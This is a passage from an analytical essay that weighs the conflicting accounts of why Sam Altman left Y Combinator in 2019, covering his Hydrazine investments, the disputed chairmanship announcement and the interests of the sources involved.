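Altman called himself "extremely not a fighter" in the same interview, yet he spent years confronting powerful people on behalf of others. He may find it easier to be blunt with an opponent than to disappoint a colleague, which would fit the complaints at both Loopt and OpenAI.

### Hydrazine Capital and Altman's own investments

Altman had founded a venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, in 2012. Fortune (2023) reports that he made $5 million from the sale of Loopt and used it to start the fund with Thiel's backing. A Forbes passage quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz put the fund's size at $20 million and named Thiel as its main investor. The same passage cites a 2016 New Yorker profile as reporting that 75 per cent of Hydrazine's money went into YC companies.

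According to Hagey, Thiel liked to present himself as a contrarian, and Hydrazine made some unusual bets on nuclear energy, but much of its success came from the general boom in YC's start-ups. Thiel valued Altman because he knew the founders and they trusted him.

A president of YC helps decide which companies get in, and can steer attention and investors towards the ones he likes. If he also owns part of some of them, the others have reason to wonder whether they are being treated equally. *Recent Posts By Paul Graham* lists a new policy on partners' investments, dated three weeks before the handover. The book says that Altman imposed rules of his own on partners and outside investors to limit favouritism, and that enforcing them exhausted him.

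TechCrunch reported in August 2014 that Altman had stopped making personal investments through Hydrazine, according to the extract on Lenz. But according to the book, he used Hydrazine that autumn to lead a financing round for Reddit, the discussion site from YC's first batch. He may have made an exception because the company was so old. He joined Reddit's board, served as its chief executive for eight days, and helped bring back its co-founder Steve Huffman to run it. Reddit arguably needed the help, but Altman was investing in a YC company and helping to run it while he was president of YC.

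Hydrazine also outlasted his presidency. The University of Michigan put $75 million into Hydrazine's fourth fund in 2023 (Mathews, 2023, *The University of Michigan wrote Sam Altman's venture capital firm a $75M check*). Altman had a conflict of interest, but it is weak evidence of deceit because his interest in Hydrazine was public. A case of a founder losing out to a company in which Altman held shares would be much stronger evidence against him.

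### Complaints about his attention

By 2016 Altman had many projects. After reading that year's New Yorker profile of him, Lashinsky (2016) called him a master networker and an empire builder in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. According to Hagey's book, YC's partners were irritated that the profile was about Altman rather than YC. After Donald Trump's election, Altman studied Trump's voters, briefly considered running for governor of California, and started a platform to support politicians who shared his views.

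Altman had already handed over much of the daily work. In September 2016, two and a half years into his presidency, *YC Changes* (Altman, 2016) announced that Michael Seibel would run the start-up programme. Altman became president of "YC Group", responsible for starting new units, and planned to teach a large online course. Such delegation is normal in a growing organisation, and he did it openly. It also freed him to spend his time on whatever interested him most, which is close to what critics at Loopt had complained about.

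The announcement listed OpenAI as one of four groups that YC Research was supporting. Livingston had donated to OpenAI at its launch and knew Altman was involved, so her later surprise must have been about how much of his time it took. While OpenAI remained a nonprofit supported by YC, Altman could treat it as part of his job at YC and put off choosing between them.

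## Why Altman left Y Combinator: the conflicting accounts

Altman gave up the presidency of YC in March 2019. Graham, Livingston and the partners who spoke anonymously to reporters agree that OpenAI had been drawing him away from YC. They disagree about whether the partners had already lost trust in him and whether he could have stayed.

Livingston seems to have taken his absence hardest. According to Transformer's review of Hagey's and Hao's books, she was so hurt that she reportedly did not speak to him for years. They were evidently on better terms by November 2023, since Altman later told The Social Radars that she sent him "the nicest note or tweet" the week OpenAI's board fired him. In that interview, she and Levy asked for his fondest memories of running YC, then moved on to OpenAI without asking how he came to leave.

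Her denial that YC fired Altman is more credible because someone so hurt had little reason to protect his reputation. But years of silence are hard to reconcile with the amicable parting that she and Graham now describe.

### Graham and Livingston's account

Graham rejected the word "fired" in December 2023, in comments to Hagey's newspaper for the article *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," he said, adding that the word was wrong because Altman had agreed immediately. Graham's wife, Jessica Livingston, told the paper that he was correct.

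Graham gave a fuller account on Twitter in 2024, which Daring Fireball reproduces. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive. Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, YC should find somebody else, and he agreed. Graham wrote that they would also have been fine with Altman finding another chief executive for OpenAI and working full-time on YC.

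The couple told the story again in The Social Radars' *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026), released on 19 March, a few weeks before the New Yorker article. They said that OpenAI had grown bigger than Altman had imagined and that YC was "getting a little bit neglected". After the news about the subsidiary, they had a "heart to heart" with him, told him he could not do both jobs, and asked whether he agreed that YC needed a successor. They said he was "very fine about it", and that they would have been "psyched" if he had handed OpenAI to someone else instead.

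There are good reasons to believe this account. Graham and Livingston took part in the conversation and have described it on the record, and their story has stayed much the same since 2023. It also gives a sensible reason for the timing, because running a company that has taken investors' money is a bigger commitment than co-chairing a nonprofit laboratory. They also acknowledge that there were problems beforehand. Livingston said on the podcast that Altman's distraction had made her sad, and one of the hosts compared YC to a barefoot child who didn't get much love.

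Graham blames part of the trouble on himself. When he chose Altman, he reasoned that Altman gets whatever he wants, so YC could not fail if its success was the only way for Altman to succeed. He now thinks he should have told Altman in 2014 that he could work on nothing else. When one of the hosts suggested that Altman might have said no, Graham said he thought Altman would have accepted, because Altman's other schemes came later.

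Altman agrees with them on the main points. In the New Yorker passage that Daring Fireball quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that he has maintained in public and in recent depositions that YC never fired him. He also told them that he did not resist leaving.

### The reports that YC forced him out

The Washington Post published a very different account in November 2023, within days of Altman's firing from OpenAI. According to Gulf News' reprint, *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, three people told the Post that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to remove Altman. The Post's sources said that Altman put his own priorities ahead of his duties, and that his absences annoyed his colleagues and some of the start-ups he was supposed to help. They also complained about his personal investments, but the paper described these complaints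 as separate from the reasons for his removal. Graham did not respond to the paper's request for comment.

A month later the Journal reported that YC's leaders had asked Altman to resign. According to its sources, by early 2018 he was barely present at YC's headquarters, and longtime partners were losing faith in him as a leader. They also worried that YC Research, which had operated without their involvement since 2015, was taking him away from YC's main business. The circumstances of his exit stayed private for years, and even Thiel did not know them.

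These two reports disagree about who did the asking. The Post's sources said it was mainly Graham, and Graham said it was mainly Livingston. Both may be partly right, since Graham could have made the journey and let Livingston do most of the talking. More importantly, both reports are mainly about Altman neglecting his job. His colleagues thought he was doing it badly because he was hardly there, and Graham and Livingston largely share that complaint.

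The New Yorker added an allegation of dishonesty. Farrow and Marantz wrote that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston then spoke frankly with Altman. Afterwards, Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Farrow and Marantz also wrote that Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman had to leave because the partners mistrusted him, and that he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

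Graham replied on Twitter in April 2026, in posts collected by Daring Fireball. He denied having removed Altman over the partners' distrust, and said he kept insisting on this because false accounts of his own actions annoyed him, not to defend Altman. He also gave a different account of the remark about lying. In his version, after Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham answered that Altman had assured YC's founders of the opposite, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying".

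Graham's explanation is plausible, and it makes the remark much less damaging. "Lying to us all the time" describes a habit, whereas Graham remembers offering two possible explanations for a single false assurance. He added that every YC president tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor made the same mistake. If so, the assurance reveals little about Altman in particular.

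Even Graham's account has some bearing on how Altman led, because in it Altman gave YC's founders a false picture of his colleagues' feelings. He either didn't know that several of them were unhappy, which would be a serious failing in the leader of a fairly small partnership, or knew and kept it from the people who had appointed him. The second would closely match what Hagey found elsewhere.

The two versions may describe different conversations. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Graham spoke to "colleagues", while Graham recalls talking to one partner. A note or message from that time would show which wording is more accurate.

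### Which came first, the complaints or the subsidiary?

The New Yorker's account and Graham's reply contradict each other on when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. If they complained to him in 2018, he and Livingston already had a reason to want Altman out before OpenAI changed its structure. But if he heard about it only after Altman resigned, their unhappiness cannot have been his reason for acting.

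Graham's later comments give his account some support. He said that he and Livingston had since learned to ask the partners themselves whether they were happy, which suggests that they had not done so while Altman was president. Graham had also withdrawn from YC's management years earlier. But the Journal independently dates the partners' loss of faith to around early 2018, a year before Altman left, and it is hard to believe that Livingston and Graham heard nothing of it.

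The published dates are hard to reconcile with Graham's account. YC announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was moving from president to chairman. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary three days later, on 11 March, and according to Graham that announcement prompted the conversation about Altman's departure. YC named a new president, Geoff Ralston, in May, which is why some accounts seem to date the departure two months later.

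OpenAI must have planned the subsidiary for some time, and Altman may well have told Graham and Livingston about it privately. Years later, they could easily confuse hearing of the plan with reading the announcement, so Graham did not necessarily make the story up. But the conversation must have taken place earlier than they remember. That leaves more time for the New Yorker's sequence, in which partners complained, Graham and Livingston confronted Altman, and he took some time to go.

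Emails would probably settle the matter. A 2018 message from a partner to Graham complaining about Altman would show that Graham's memory is wrong. Messages showing that Graham and Livingston first raised the succession when they heard about the subsidiary would support him. Farrow and Marantz say they relied partly on "contemporaneous materials" about Altman's time at YC, but they quote none in the passage.

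### Did Altman have a real choice?

The dispute is partly about the word "fired". Graham told the New Yorker that he and Livingston lacked the legal power to fire anyone, and that "all we could do was apply moral pressure". If so, Altman can truthfully say that they never fired him, however hard they pushed. But Graham's statement also makes it harder to describe the conversation as a neutral request to pick a job, since people don't usually need moral pressure to make a free choice.

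A more useful test is whether Altman could have remained president by giving up OpenAI. If so, he left because he preferred OpenAI, even if Livingston forced him to decide. If the partners would not have kept him on any terms, they removed him and presented it as a choice to be polite.

Graham says YC's leaders would gladly have kept Altman. The Journal's report that they asked him to resign implies that they would not have, unless its sources reported a request to choose as a request to resign. Someone who heard about the conversation second-hand, and saw Altman leave soon afterwards, might well have described it that way.

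But Altman was probably already leaning heavily toward OpenAI by the time anyone offered him the choice. He was spending more of his time there, and had either taken or was about to take the job of running its new company. Graham and Livingston said on The Social Radars that they told him they understood he wanted to work on AI, then asked whether he agreed that YC needed a successor, which is what one would ask someone who had already chosen. They may sincerely have been willing to keep him, but they risked little by saying so when they expected him to leave.

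Graham and Livingston might have welcomed Altman back while several of the people who worked under him hoped he would leave. Both groups would then be describing their own side of the exit accurately. We would need to see what Livingston wrote to him before he answered, or a record of the partners discussing what to do if he picked YC, to know whether he could have stayed.

### The chairmanship that YC took back

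Altman did not plan to leave YC altogether. The Journal reported that he proposed becoming chairman to smooth his exit, then announced the change in a post on YC's website. The partnership had never agreed to it, and YC later deleted the post.

The New Yorker passage in Daring Fireball also describes how YC changed its wording about Altman's role. YC's May 2019 post naming its new president included an asterisk and the line "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC." A few months later, YC changed the line to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, then removed it. As late as 2021, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman. Altman says he was not aware of this until much later.

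These edits are the hardest part of the dispute to reconcile with an easy parting. They show that YC publicly gave Altman a continuing role and then withdrew it. Graham's short accounts leave out the chairmanship, and his 2024 statement suggests that Altman agreed to leave and then left. The edits fit the New Yorker's report that Altman was resisting in practice, although he may have agreed at once to give up the presidency and still hoped for a smaller role.

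They also come closer than anything else at YC to the evidence that Altman's harshest critics need. If the Journal is right, Altman told the public that he was getting a job his colleagues had not given him, and he would have known whether the partnership had agreed. The announcement also helped him by making his exit look like a promotion.

Altman may have mistaken someone's informal yes for a decision, which would be careless but not dishonest. He reportedly told some partners that he would become chairman, so he wasn't hiding the plan from everybody. In May, two months after the first announcement, a post on YC's website about his successor still included the claim. If the partners had firmly refused, it is odd that they let YC repeat it. Perhaps they were still negotiating, or nobody wanted a public argument with Altman while a new president was starting.

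The 2021 filing is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers and administrators often copy biographical details from older documents and Altman had little obvious to gain from an outdated title in a regulatory form. It would be much stronger evidence if he had reviewed or signed it. The useful records for the announcement are its drafts, the name of whoever approved them, and any message in which a partner told Altman that he could not be chairman. If he published the announcement after receiving such a message, an innocent explanation would be unlikely.

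### Anonymous partners and interested friends

The people who say that YC removed Altman have mostly stayed anonymous, while those who deny it have given their names. Normally this would favour the denial, because anonymous sources risk little by exaggerating. Some of YC's partners also had grievances. The Journal reports that Altman caused tension by barring other partners from running their own investment funds while he kept his.

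Still, three news organisations reached broadly similar conclusions, and the New Yorker's reporters spoke to several YC founders and partners. This is stronger evidence than one disgruntled colleague's account in one newspaper, but the reports don't count as three independent confirmations, because YC had few senior partners and the same people may have spoken to all three. The more serious charge, that Altman lost the partners' trust by lying, was also the last to be published, after more than two years of public argument about his honesty at OpenAI.

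Graham and Livingston have an interest too. In May 2026, Gruber reported that YC owns about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI, which would be worth about $5.1 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. He argued that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose the stake. They should, but the figure comes from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors, so the case for discounting Graham's word also relies on an anonymous source.

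Gruber also writes that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, which is less certain. Graham would need to own about 39 per cent of YC's holding in OpenAI to have even $2 billion through YC, and he had sold part of his interest in YC to Altman and Thiel in 2014. His share could still be worth a great deal.

Money probably does not explain why Graham denies firing Altman. He was already denying it in December 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at up to $86 billion and a 0.6 per cent stake would have been worth roughly $0.5 billion. The possible gain has since grown about tenfold, and his account has barely changed. Half a billion dollars is still a strong motive, though. Graham also has a non-financial reason to deny it, because he chose Altman and publicly vouched for his character.

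Altman also had a financial link to OpenAI through YC. Gruber quotes Marcus's December 2023 objection that Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI while owning part of YC, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus thought the indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman's statement was true of shares he held directly, but it left out the indirect stake, which a listener would have wanted to know about.

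In Daring Fireball, Gruber points out that "we didn't want him to leave" is a different claim from "Sam Altman is honest", which Graham conspicuously avoided saying. Graham had praised Altman's benevolence unprompted in 2014. But here he was answering a specific story about his own conduct, so his silence on the wider question is weak evidence of what he privately thinks.

Altman's denials in depositions carry more weight than his interviews, because lying under oath is a crime. But he could safely swear he was "never fired" if nobody had the legal power to fire him. A lawyer would need to ask specifically whether anyone asked him to resign, whether he could have stayed, and who approved the chairmanship.

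The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 was an opportunity to question Graham and Livingston about Altman's departure from YC, but Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) does not name either of them as a witness. It reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner along with older criticism of his career. When Musk's lawyer tried to bring in the New Yorker article, the judge upheld an objection. The deposition transcripts may contain more about YC. Livingston's testimony would be the most useful, since she and Graham both say that she was the one who told Altman he had to choose.
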